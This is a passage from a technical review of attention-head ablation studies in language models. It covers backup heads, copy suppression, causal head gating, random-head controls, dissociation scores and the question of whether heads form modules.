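Ranking heads by single removals can miss two heads that do the same job, as these invented scores show.

| Heads removed (invented data) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Head A | 94% |
| Head B | 93% |
| Both | 20% |

If an experimenter then removes the top twenty heads, both of these remain, and the model may seem not to depend on any heads for this task.

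In GPT-2 Small, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) identified three heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification, the *name movers*, and eight *backup* heads that can do the same job. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers lowers the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

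To find backups, they measure how much a head's effect grows once other heads are gone. Let $S$ be a set of heads already known to matter, $z_M$ the model's logits with the heads in $M$ removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ the size of a change in the logits. The score for head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Using accuracy instead of logits, head B in the invented example scores (94 − 20) − (95 − 93) = 72, given that head A has been removed. A head would score 0 if it never mattered or if it mattered equally in both conditions.

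In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method that examines only the intact model. To check whether any similar damage would expose the same backups, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads that did about as much harm at about the same depth. The figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also removed the name movers while holding the selected backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. This shows that the change in these backups' outputs accounted for much of the repair.

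The method starts from a set of important heads, so it can't find a group in which no head looks important by itself. "Backup" may also misdescribe what these heads normally do. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups in GPT-2 Small copy names on other texts even when nothing has been removed.

### Heads that work against the right answer

A model completing "All's fair in love and" might repeat "love", which is already in the text. In *Copy Suppression* (2024), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that prevents this. Earlier layers raise the score of "love". Head 7 of layer 10 then attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism, *copy suppression*, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

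Copying gives the right answer in indirect object identification. When the model is about to write "Mary", the same head attends to "Mary" in the text and lowers its score, although not enough to change the answer. Removing the head therefore improves the model's margin on this task, but it makes predictions on ordinary text worse on average. A better score on one task after removal doesn't show that a head is useless or harmful in general. It also matters whether a ranking keeps the sign of each head's effect. The gradient method of Michel and colleagues uses absolute values, so it would give a high rank to a head that strongly opposes the right answer.

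Copy suppression also produces self-repair. If a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first head also removes the suppression it caused, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In this case, 0.3 is a fair measure of the first head's overall contribution. In the GPT-2 Small task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers. Backup heads accounted for part of the rest by attending more to the right name.

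Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general happens because the removal releases opposition that was already there. If a backup switched on only when an important component failed, its contribution should stay flat as the experimenters weakened the signal, and then jump. In models judging whether statements were true, they tested 81 downstream components and found that the contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. The same was true of seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small, and all seven offset the name movers' signal.

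This makes it less likely that models contain components that act only when others fail. Backups still matter in removal experiments, because a head whose contribution rises steadily as another head weakens can keep the score high after that other head is gone. Most of the evidence also comes from neurons on one kind of question, and the straight-line relationships hold only within the range of outputs that the components normally produce.

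Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models during the same name task. They compared the models when the removed heads' direct effects added up to 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the margin ended slightly above normal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin still fell by about 0.38 logits.

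Much of the difference came from copy suppression. In the intact small model, copy-suppression heads reduced the correct name's advantage by an amount equal to about 25% of the final margin, compared with 5% in the large one. The small model therefore had much more suppression to lose when heads were removed. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models.

Most of the experiments on copying, translation and reasoning used models with several billion parameters, so this trend would make their results easier to trust. But the evidence for it comes mainly from one model family and one task, and Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss on factual prompts. Still, the result shows that equal falls in score don't imply equal reliance on the removed heads. For example, a small model could rely on its retrieval heads as much as a large one but lose less when they are removed.

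### Learning a gate for every head

Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, scores all the heads together, so each head's score reflects which others are active. Training adjusts a gate $G_h$ on every head $h$, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;\,G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the model's error on the correct outputs $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ rewards keeping heads and a negative $\lambda$ rewards removing them. The reward is small enough that it mainly moves the gates of heads that have little effect on the error.

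The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda=0$. From that starting point, they fit them twice more, with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and a negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. They classify each head by comparing its $G^+$ and $G^-$.

| Class | Gate when training favours keeping heads | Gate when training favours removing heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
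| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.97 and 0.04 scores 0.93 for irrelevance, because the model does equally well with or without it. As a check, Nam and colleagues switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the correct output less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

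For their ten random starts, the table gives the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B with a facilitation score of at least 0.5.

| Task | In every fit | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task. Heads A and B in the invented example show how this can happen. When training favours removal, one fit may keep A and drop B, while another does the reverse. A single fit would then class one head as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, even though they are interchangeable.

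Some heads even changed from helping to hindering between fits. On syntax, 59.2% of heads counted as interfering in at least one fit and 68.5% counted as facilitating in at least one, so at least 27.7% were in both groups at some point. The results for mathematics were much more consistent, so a list of important heads from a single fit is more trustworthy there than for syntax.

Gating results also depend on what replaces a head's output, because a gate of 0 is the same as zero ablation. If later layers rely on a head's large constant output, training will keep its gate open and the head will count as facilitating, even if it carries no information about the current text. The gates also adapt to one another during training, which can produce a set of heads that is enough for the task without showing that the intact model normally relies on that set.

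### Choosing and reporting a removal

Reports of removal experiments should state exactly what replaced the head's output and which texts the replacement came from. Repeating the experiment with a second kind of removal is an easy check. If zero ablation and resampling both harm a task far more than removing random heads in the same way, the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of either method. If zero ablation does severe harm but substituting the head's average output over the task's own prompts does almost none, the model may need only the part of the output that stays the same across those prompts. That part could be a technical offset or a real instruction, such as the request to translate into French. Substituting an average over unrelated texts can help separate the two, but it may also give later layers misleading input. A better test would be to patch in the head's output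 from a matched prompt that asks for another language.

Experimenters should remove heads both singly and in groups, and record whether each removal raises or lowers the score. They can't try every group, but they can remove the heads already known to matter and then test each remaining head again. For a model with 1,024 heads and 20 already removed, Gong and colleagues' method takes 2,010 runs over the test texts, two for each of the 1,004 remaining heads and two for reference.

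## How can a specific loss be told from general damage?

Even a well-chosen method of removal shows only that a model needs certain heads for one task. Before calling the loss specific, experimenters have to rule out the ways in which general damage can look specific. A full test has seven steps:

1. Check that the code removes the chosen heads and nothing else.
2. Rank the heads on one set of texts and measure the damage on another.
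3. Choose what to measure: the target ability, close relatives of it, unrelated abilities, and prediction error on ordinary text.
4. Remove growing numbers of heads from the top of the ranking, and run every test at each size.
5. Repeat this with many random sets of heads, matched to the chosen heads by layer and by the size of the vectors they write.
6. Compare the losses on the different abilities, allowing for the losses that random removal causes.
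7. Read the damaged model's answers and count each kind of error.

### Checking the code and the ranking

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake at the first step in existing code for GPT-2 Small. Each layer of that model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, and the output matrix then mixes them into one vector of 768 numbers. The code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the mixing, so it deleted part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

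Huang compared the faulty removal with a correct one on a copying task. The model reads four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. The two methods' estimates of how much each of the 144 heads matters correlated at only 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. The faulty code also produces a ranking, so the mistake would not have been visible in the output. A short test can catch it by checking whether the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers before the mixing.

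The second step is to test the heads on new texts, in case some ranked highly only because they suited the texts used for the ranking. Huang chose heads on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. The order of the heads hardly changed between the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads on 997 sentences and tested removals on 1,012 others.

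Dura and colleagues chose and tested heads on the same 32 word problems, which makes it more likely that chance affected the result. They also made lists using head outputs saved from a different problem's chain of thought. Removing the heads on those lists left the model with two or three correct answers out of 32, depending on the ranking measure. The severe damage therefore doesn't require outputs saved from the same problem. But the direct-answer prompt that received those outputs still belonged to the test problem, so this only partly substitutes for new data.

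### Random heads that resemble the chosen ones

Removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others, so a fair control removes heads from the same layers as the heads being tested. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, both groups came from layer 3. The control heads were the ones whose attention to the helpful words in a sentence had not grown as the model got better at telling word senses apart.

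Huang's top five heads were three from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. Each matched set had the same number of heads from each layer but excluded the five chosen heads. Layer 0 has only 12 heads, so without this exclusion about 62% of the matched sets would contain at least one of the three heads chosen from that layer, and the control would partly repeat the removal being tested.

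Huang matched control heads to the chosen heads by layer, but not by the length of the vectors they write, which can vary widely within a layer. Zeroing a head that writes long vectors pushes the model further from its usual state, whatever information the head carries. A stricter control would pair each chosen head with others in its layer that write vectors of similar average length.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen heads, the one-sided p-value is

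$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

With a single random set, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5, however large the gap. With 19 sets it can fall to 0.05, and with 1,000 to 0.001.

Huang compared the chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, making that word about a third less probable. None of the 2,000 control sets had so large an effect. The random sets lowered it by 0.029 nats on average, and the middle 90% of them ranged from −0.033 to 0.113. An experimenter who drew only one random set could have found that removing it helped slightly, or that it did more than a quarter as much damage as removing a chosen head.

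Huang's study removed each head alone and then averaged the effects of five heads at a time, so its 1,000 random draws needed no extra runs of the model. This method can't detect heads that compensate for one another, because it never removes them together. To control for the removal of a group, experimenters have to remove all the heads in each random group at once and run the tests again.

Lasnier and colleagues drew new random heads for every translation, so one unusually harmless or harmful draw can't distort their average. But this design mixes differences between sets of heads with differences between sentences, so it doesn't show how often a fixed random set would do as much damage as the chosen heads.

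### Choosing the other tests

Tests of unrelated abilities reveal broad damage, and tests of abilities similar to the target show how narrow a loss is. Prediction error on ordinary text helps detect general damage because almost any kind of damage should raise it.

Sometimes scores fall further on other tests than on the one the heads were chosen for. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that link grammatically related words, such as "placed" and "on" in "placed the book on the shelf". They spread these heads' attention evenly over the earlier tokens, except that the first token kept its usual share. They then tested GPT-2 XL on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and on predicting the last word of a passage.

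| Heads disabled in GPT-2 XL | Fall in grammar score | Fall in last-word score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for a direct grammatical link | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for a link through an intermediate word | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
| Both groups together | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

All these drops were larger than those from removing random heads. Although the heads were chosen for grammar, the last-word score fell three to five times as far as the grammar score. The heads may serve much more than grammar, but the last-word test may also be more sensitive to any damage, since a model that guesses still gets half the sentence pairs right and almost none of the last words.

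Tests that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 language models short everyday scenarios. When soup was on the stove and someone turned the stove on, the models did well at choosing "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, they often failed to choose "colder", the intended answer. People showed the same pattern. Choosing control tasks by the intact model's score is therefore safer than choosing them by how similar they seem.

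### The dissociation score

Gema and colleagues combined two losses into one number when they tested the heads found by LOCOS. Let $R(k)$ be the model's score on NoLiMa, the test of retrieval by meaning, after the removal of $k$ heads. Let $P(k)$ be its average accuracy on three tasks that need no supplied text: naming the country of a city, answering 100 questions about popular facts, and adding or subtracting two numbers. The relative losses are

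$$\Delta R(k)=\frac{R(0)-R(k)}{R(0)},\qquad \Delta P(k)=\frac{P(0)-P(k)}{P(0)}$$

and the dissociation score is

$$DS(k)=\Delta R(k)-\Delta P(k)$$

A score of 1 means the model has lost all retrieval but kept all its stored facts and arithmetic. A score of 0 means retrieval fell by the same proportion as stored facts and arithmetic.

Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on NoLiMa before any heads were removed. Removing 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.000, so $\Delta R=(0.401-0.000)/0.401=1$. The table gives the same calculation for two methods that rank heads by literal copying.

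| How the heads were ranked | $\Delta R$ after 5 heads | $\Delta R$ after 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Literal copying, needle test | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Literal copying, NoLiMa | −0.07 | 0.16 |

Removing random heads never gave a $\Delta R$ above 0.11. Gema and colleagues report that removing the LOCOS heads left recall of stored facts and performance on arithmetic near their original levels, so $\Delta P$ was close to 0 and the dissociation score was close to 1. If $\Delta P$ was also 0 for the heads from the needle test, their dissociation score was 0.27.

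LOCOS reached a higher peak dissociation score than both literal-copying rankings and random selection in all six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. Removing 50 heads from Qwen3-32B left a NoLiMa score of 0.077, so its dissociation score was below 1. In four of the other models, retrieval fell nearly to zero, so their dissociation scores at 50 heads depended almost entirely on how much of the other abilities survived. Removing heads from the bottom of the LOCOS ranking gave scores near 0 in all six models.

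This comparison left out the ranking by attention to the passage, which had beaten LOCOS in Gemma-3-27B when 20 or 50 heads were removed. The results therefore don't show that LOCOS finds the most specific heads in that model.

Different patterns of damage can also produce the same score. It is 0.6 if retrieval falls by 60% and nothing else changes, but also if retrieval disappears and the other abilities fall by 40%. Averaging three control tasks can conceal a severe loss in one of them. If the intact model gets everything right and a removal lowers only its arithmetic accuracy, to 40%, $\Delta P$ is just 0.2.

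Choosing how many heads to remove by which number gives the highest score favours every ranking, even a useless one. The score is 0 when no heads are removed, so its peak can't be negative, and random variation can only push the peak up. A fair control would therefore also use the peak for each random set, not the random sets' average.

### Allowing for random damage

The dissociation score doesn't subtract the damage done by removing random heads. This matters little in Qwen3-8B, where that damage was small, but it matters a lot in the experiment by Dura and colleagues. There, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy with a chain of thought from 65.63% to 0.00%, while removing random heads lowered it to 37.50%, a relative loss of 43%.

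| Task in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Relative loss, selected heads | Relative loss, random heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Direct answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bare equation | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

Subtracting the loss from the random control changes which task seems to suffer most, from chains of thought to bare equations. But the subtraction may understate the damage to chains of thought, because their accuracy had already reached zero, so the difference couldn't have exceeded 0.57. With so few problems, the safest conclusion is that the heads matter for both tasks, though how much they matter for each relative to the other is unknown.

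The method used to choose a control can also change its strength. Dura and colleagues also ranked heads by how much patching raised the right answer's margin. Removing the heads selected this way left 2 of 32 chain-of-thought answers correct, while removing the heads selected with random vectors left 9. The gap was smaller when they ranked heads by divergence, with 0 and 4 answers correct, respectively.

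Huang tested whether removing five chosen heads from GPT-2 Small hurt copying more than arithmetic, and compared the gap with those from removing random sets of heads. Removing the chosen heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats in copying and by about 0.273 in arithmetic, a gap of 0.139. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 showed a gap at least as large ($p=0.078$). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 Small, no random set matched the gap for the chosen heads. The five heads in GPT-2 Small clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic is weak.

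### Scores that can't move

GPT-2 Small solved none of Huang's addition problems, so its accuracy on them couldn't fall. It solved 99.5% of the copying items, where accuracy could fall, but the model could also become much less confident without changing any answers. Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the average probability it gave the right word from about 44% to about 29%, and a word with a 29% probability can still be the model's first choice.

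Huang used log probability to choose and test the heads because it avoids both limits. Brinton and colleagues did something similar with grammar. In many languages, their models almost always scored the grammatical sentence higher than the ungrammatical one, so they measured the difference between the two scores.

When a model can't do a task, though, a graded score may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. GPT-2 Small can't add, so the probability it gives to "19" after "7 + 12" probably reflects little more than a tendency to predict some number there. A removal that lowers this probability therefore hasn't damaged any ability to add.

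Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model can guess. Removing 100 retrieval heads from Mistral-7B lowered its chain-of-thought score on MMLU from 43.6% to 24.8%, in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. That is a relative loss of 43%. But guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the model had lost everything it could lose. A better measure subtracts the guessing level $c$:

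$$\frac{R(0)-R(k)}{R(0)-c}$$

Here it gives 18.8/18.6, or about 1. If an experimenter used this task as the unrelated control and forgot to correct for guessing, a complete loss on it would appear as 0.43. If the target ability were also completely lost, the dissociation score would be 0.57, even though the loss was not specific to the target.

Control tasks can also be too easy. Asking Qwen3-8B which country Paris is in, or what 47 + 23 is, may reveal only very severe damage, while NoLiMa was hard enough that the intact model scored only 0.401. The same kind of sum is too hard for GPT-2 Small and probably too easy for Qwen3-8B, so it isn't a good control in either model. A more informative control would use less well-known facts that the intact model recalls about 40% of the time. Experimenters could also check that a control task responds to damage by removing more and more random heads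 until the score falls.

### One wrong token

Counting a long answer as correct only if every token is right can make general damage look like a specific loss. Suppose a removal makes the model wrong on 5% of tokens in every task, with independent errors. A one-token answer is correct 95% of the time, but a 30-token identifier is correct only $0.95^{30}\approx21\%$ of the time. If the intact model was always right, the dissociation score is $0.79-0.05=0.74$, although the damage per token is the same in both tasks.

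This can't explain the LOCOS result. NoLiMa answers have two to five tokens, so the same error rate would give a score of at most 0.18. It is a bigger concern for random identifiers and written solutions. One remedy is to give the model the correct preceding answer tokens at each step and score each prediction separately, so that earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions. This also changes the task, because the model no longer has to continue from its own mistakes.

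Researchers can read a model's answers to see which kinds of error its score counts. Dura and colleagues sort their damaged model's failures into types that include losing the words "The answer is", mixing in material from the solved example, and corrupting numbers. Only some of these are arithmetic errors. To use these types as evidence, researchers would need to count them in the intact model, the damaged model and a model with random heads removed, preferably without knowing which model gave each answer.

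### Why a second dissociation helps

When removing heads lowers one ability but not another, the first may be more sensitive to general damage. Suppose both tasks depend on one shared resource, and the removal leaves an amount $r$ of it. Let the scores be $f_1(r)$ and $f_2(r)$, neither of which rises as $r$ falls. If $f_1$ is steep and $f_2$ is flat over the range in which $r$ falls, the loss of the shared resource looks like a loss specific to task 1.

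A double dissociation rules this out. If set A harms task 1 more than set B does, then

$$f_1(r_A)<f_1(r_B)\;\Rightarrow\; r_A<r_B\;\Rightarrow\; f_2(r_A)\le f_2(r_B)$$

so set B can't harm task 2 more than set A does. If it does, no single shared resource can explain the results, however much the tasks differ in difficulty or scoring. The argument assumes that losing more of the resource never helps. Heads that work against the right answer break that assumption, so experimenters should check whether any removal raises a score.

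A double dissociation found by removing one particular number of heads may be due to chance in the choice of that number. Plotting scores against the number of heads removed shows whether the pattern holds over a range, and also lets us compare removals that do equal damage. The scores below are invented.

| Heads removed (invented data) | Copying | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 |
| 10 from set A | 60 | 84 |
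| 20 from set A | 30 | 82 |
| 150 at random | 60 | 68 |
| 250 at random | 30 | 41 |

Comparing the removal of 20 set A heads with the removal of 20 random heads would show only that removing set A harms copying more. In the last row, random damage is severe enough to bring copying down to 30, and translation falls to about 41. If copying were merely the more fragile task, removing set A would also have brought translation down to about 41. It left translation at 82, so the damage is different in kind from random damage.

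If translation had instead been equal after the two removals whenever copying was equal, removing set A would just be a more efficient way of doing general damage. The comparison needs scores that aren't close to their minimum or maximum, and enough random sets to show how much their results vary. Gong and colleagues made a simple version of this comparison between the name movers and other sets of heads whose removal did about as much harm.

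The correlation between the number of heads removed and a model's score doesn't show how far the score fell, so it can't replace the full curve. In the DeCoRe paper, Gema and colleagues removed growing numbers of retrieval heads or random heads and tested recall of stored facts. On TriviaQA, a quiz answered from memory, the number of heads removed correlated with the score at −0.98 for retrieval heads and −0.97 for random ones. They conclude that recall relies on a broader mechanism. But the correlation measures how steadily the score declines, and a steady loss of one point gives the same value as a steady loss of fifty. Their observation that the two curves were fairly similar is better evidence of general damage.

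On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlations were −0.06 for retrieval heads and −0.80 for random heads. Removing retrieval heads had a negligible effect on this test, so their removal doesn't harm performance on every task.

### What the main studies tested

The table compares the removal experiments by what they can say about specificity.

| Ability and study | Heads removed | Control | Other abilities tested | Result |
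|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Wu and colleagues | 50 or 100 retrieval heads (5% or 10%) | Random heads | General knowledge, mathematics, questions joining several facts | Specific compared with direct knowledge questions; shared with chain-of-thought answers |
| Copying, Huang | 5 heads, one at a time | 1,000 random and 1,000 layer-matched sets | Arithmetic | Not shown to be specific in GPT-2 Small; specific in DistilGPT2 |
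| Copying and word meaning, Feucht and colleagues | Growing numbers of token or concept induction heads | Each set serves as a control for the other | Nonsense copying, word translation, synonyms, antonyms | Specific in two Llama models; less clear in two others |
| Retrieval by meaning, Gema and colleagues | 50 LOCOS heads (4% in Qwen3-8B) | Random and bottom-ranked heads | Stored facts, arithmetic, literal retrieval | Specific compared with facts and arithmetic; shared with literal retrieval |
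| Translation, Lasnier and colleagues | 1% or more, language heads or translation heads | As many random heads | None outside translation | Not tested |
| Translation, Brinton and colleagues | 10 heads (1% in Llama-3.1-8B) | Random heads from the same layers | General knowledge, grammar | Shared with general knowledge; smaller effect on grammar |
| Reasoning, Dura and colleagues | 12 heads on average (3.6%) | Random heads, and heads chosen with random vectors | Direct answers, bare equations | Shared with arithmetic |
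| Reasoning, Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Growing numbers of combining heads | Random and preserving heads | None outside word problems | Not tested |

Whether a loss counts as specific depends on which other abilities are tested. The LOCOS heads look specialised when compared on arithmetic but not on literal retrieval, which a test of arithmetic alone would not have shown. The word-list experiments by Feucht and colleagues provide the strongest result in the table because only they found a double dissociation, and they found it between two closely related abilities.

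Of these eight studies, only those by Huang and by Brinton and colleagues picked their random heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. The others may attribute to the chosen heads some damage that removing almost any heads from those layers would cause.

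## Do the results show that models are built from modules?

Whether a few heads count as a module when removing them causes a specific loss depends on which meaning of "module" is used, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

### What "modular" can mean

People who call a model modular may be making any of three claims:

- *Concentration:* a few heads matter far more for a task than the rest.
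- *Separation:* different tasks need different heads.
- *Independence:* each set of heads does its work without the other sets.

House wiring illustrates the difference. A main fuse is a concentrated point of failure, but it serves every room. Giving the kitchen and the bedroom their own fuses separates their circuits but doesn't make them independent, because both need the main supply.

Concentration, the claim that a task depends heavily on a few heads, requires the least evidence. Removing those heads only has to do much more harm than a good random control does. The experiments on copying and translation support this claim fairly well.

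Showing that two abilities are separate requires a double dissociation. The best example is Feucht and colleagues' word-list experiment on two Llama models, in which copying nonsense and translating words depended on different heads.

To test whether a set of heads works independently, an experimenter would have to remove the other sets, or all the other heads, and check whether the ability survives. Removing the set itself only shows what the rest of the model can't do without it. The word-list results meet a weak version of this test, since each kind of copying survived the removal of the other kind's top heads. Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, comes closer to the strong version because it can search for a small set of heads that is enough for a task. But repeated fits found different sets, and the processing blocks between the attention layers stayed on throughout.

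The translation results suggest that the language heads and the translation heads don't work independently. Adding only the language heads' output sometimes produced French that wasn't a translation, and adding only the translation heads' output sometimes produced a translation into the wrong language.

### Three ways to read the same experiments

On one view, training gives different heads different jobs, and removing a head takes away its job. This explains the word-list results. It also fits the measured outputs of some heads. *Translation Heads* compared the average outputs of the top translation head in Gemma-3-12B across 20 translation directions, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones). The similarities between directions were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, while the similarity to the head's output on ordinary web text was close to 0. The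 top language head's outputs were similar mainly when two directions had the same target language. Each head seems to have one job, and its output varies with the languages only as much as that job requires.

Specialised heads don't fully explain the results. Dutta and colleagues found heavily overlapping sets of heads for three kinds of reasoning step, and the heads that LOCOS selected for retrieval by meaning also mattered for exact copying.

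You would expect those overlaps if heads perform general operations that many tasks share, such as fetching a token or carrying over a meaning. This would explain why removing retrieval heads harms written reasoning, and why the heads that Brinton and colleagues found for translation also matter for general-knowledge questions. Even the word-list results are compatible with this explanation, because copying nonsense and translating words could need different operations.

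This view is too flexible to test unless researchers name the operation in advance and predict which tasks will fail. Otherwise, almost any overlap can count as reuse, and almost any dissociation can count as a difference between operations. The view is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Brinton and colleagues' results. The heads they studied had much larger effects in translation than in copying, although both tasks require the model to carry over a sentence's content.

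A third possibility is that most processing is spread over many heads but depends on a few vulnerable points. Removing heads at those points would disrupt many otherwise unrelated tasks. This explains the broad losses well. In the reasoning experiment by Dura and colleagues, removing heads chosen with random vectors did nearly as much damage as removing heads chosen for their role in a chain of thought. Heads that Sashida and colleagues chose for grammar mattered more for predicting the last word of a passage than for grammar.

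Distributed processing also explains how a head can look specialised without mattering much. In Pythia-410M, *Start Making Sense(s)* found heads that seemed to help settle which sense of a word is meant. At "lamb", they attended to "marinated" or "friendly", which shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. Several did so even with extra words in between, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and some did so whether the clue was a noun or a verb. The experimenters disabled the six most consistent heads by zeroing the matrices that control where they attend, and measured how well the model's internal distances between uses of a word matched people's judgements. Disabling these heads lowered the model's score by less than 1% compared with disabling control heads. In Pythia-14M, whose heads responded much less consistently to these clues, disabling the two target heads lowered the score by about 21%.

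But vulnerable points alone don't explain why some abilities survive when heads are removed. Without its LOCOS heads, Qwen3-8B lost retrieval by meaning but kept simple arithmetic and well-known facts. Adding the outputs of a few heads was also enough to make Gemma-3-12B translate. If those heads were merely overloaded, you wouldn't expect their outputs to contain an instruction as precise as "translate this into French".

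The three views can each be right about different heads. A model could have specialised heads for choosing a language, general-purpose heads for fetching text, and some early heads that nearly everything depends on.

### How separate are language heads and translation heads?

*Translation Heads* describes the two groups as mostly disjoint. For the top 5% of each in Gemma-3-12B, the Jaccard index (shared heads over heads in either set) is 0.13. That figure is easy to misread as 13% of each set. If each set has $k$ heads and they share $s$, then

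$$J=\frac{s}{2k-s}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{s}{k}=\frac{2J}{1+J}=\frac{0.26}{1.13}\approx 0.23$$

About 23% of the language heads are therefore also translation heads. Two random sets of the same size would share 5% of their heads on average, giving a Jaccard index of $0.05/1.95\approx0.026$. So the two sets are mostly separate, but their index is about five times what chance would give. Across the other models and translation directions, the index was typically below 0.2, where 0.2 would mean that a third of each set was shared.

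Part of the excess overlap may arise because the two sets of heads sit at similar depths. If both sets lay entirely within the same third of the layers, random draws from those layers would share 15% of their heads, so an overlap of 23% would be much less surprising. The way the researchers found the heads could also raise the overlap. Both kinds of corrupted prompt spoil the example translations, so a head that extracts any pattern from the examples might score well on both tests without having a special role in translation.

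The overlap could also be smaller among the heads that matter most. The index covers the top 5% of each group, but the removal experiments started with the top 1%.

### Heads that matter for many tasks

Earlier work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, found a much larger overlap. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) studied OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They ranked the heads separately for each of 14 tasks, mostly question answering and common-sense reasoning, using a gradient method like that of Michel and colleagues. For each task, they zero-ablated heads 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

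The rankings agreed somewhat from task to task. When the prompt contained five worked examples, every pair of tasks had a positive rank correlation, between 0.15 and 0.47. Without examples, the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, overlapped by 71% with the top 30% for COPA and by 76% with the top 30% for Winogrande, both common-sense tests.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the sizes of the sets, so we have to adjust these figures before comparing them with Gemma's. If $o$ is the share of heads in common and $c$ is the share expected by chance, then $(o-c)/(1-c)$ is 0 when the overlap is at chance level and 1 when the sets are identical.

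| Sets compared | Heads in common | Expected by chance | Adjusted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, language and translation heads (top 5%) | 23% | 5% | 0.19 |
| OPT-66B, ReCoRD and COPA (top 30%) | 71% | 30% | 0.59 |
| OPT-66B, ReCoRD and Winogrande (top 30%) | 76% | 30% | 0.66 |

On this scale, two different tasks in OPT-66B share far more heads than two parts of the same task in Gemma-3-12B. The comparison is rough because the ranking methods differ. The gradient score used for OPT-66B picks up any head the answer is sensitive to, while the Gemma experiment isolated one aspect of translation at a time.

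The OPT figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. If two rankings share 71% of their top 30% and the order is otherwise random, their rank correlation should be about 0.37, but Bansal and colleagues report 0.13 between ReCoRD and each of the two common-sense tests. When they removed the 70% of heads that mattered least for ReCoRD, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply. This suggests that those tests need some heads that ReCoRD doesn't, but Bansal and colleagues take it as evidence that the tasks share important heads. The sharp fall disappeared with five examples in the prompt, so the tasks may depend on more similar heads when the model can learn from examples.

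Bansal and colleagues also scored every head on the two parts of token induction, which are finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Heads that scored high on finding earlier occurrences tended to be important for the 14 tasks. Removing the least important 20% of heads lowered the model's total score for finding earlier occurrences only slightly, and the score fell steeply only after 40% of heads had been removed. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, so even heads that hardly mattered for the tasks had some capacity to copy.

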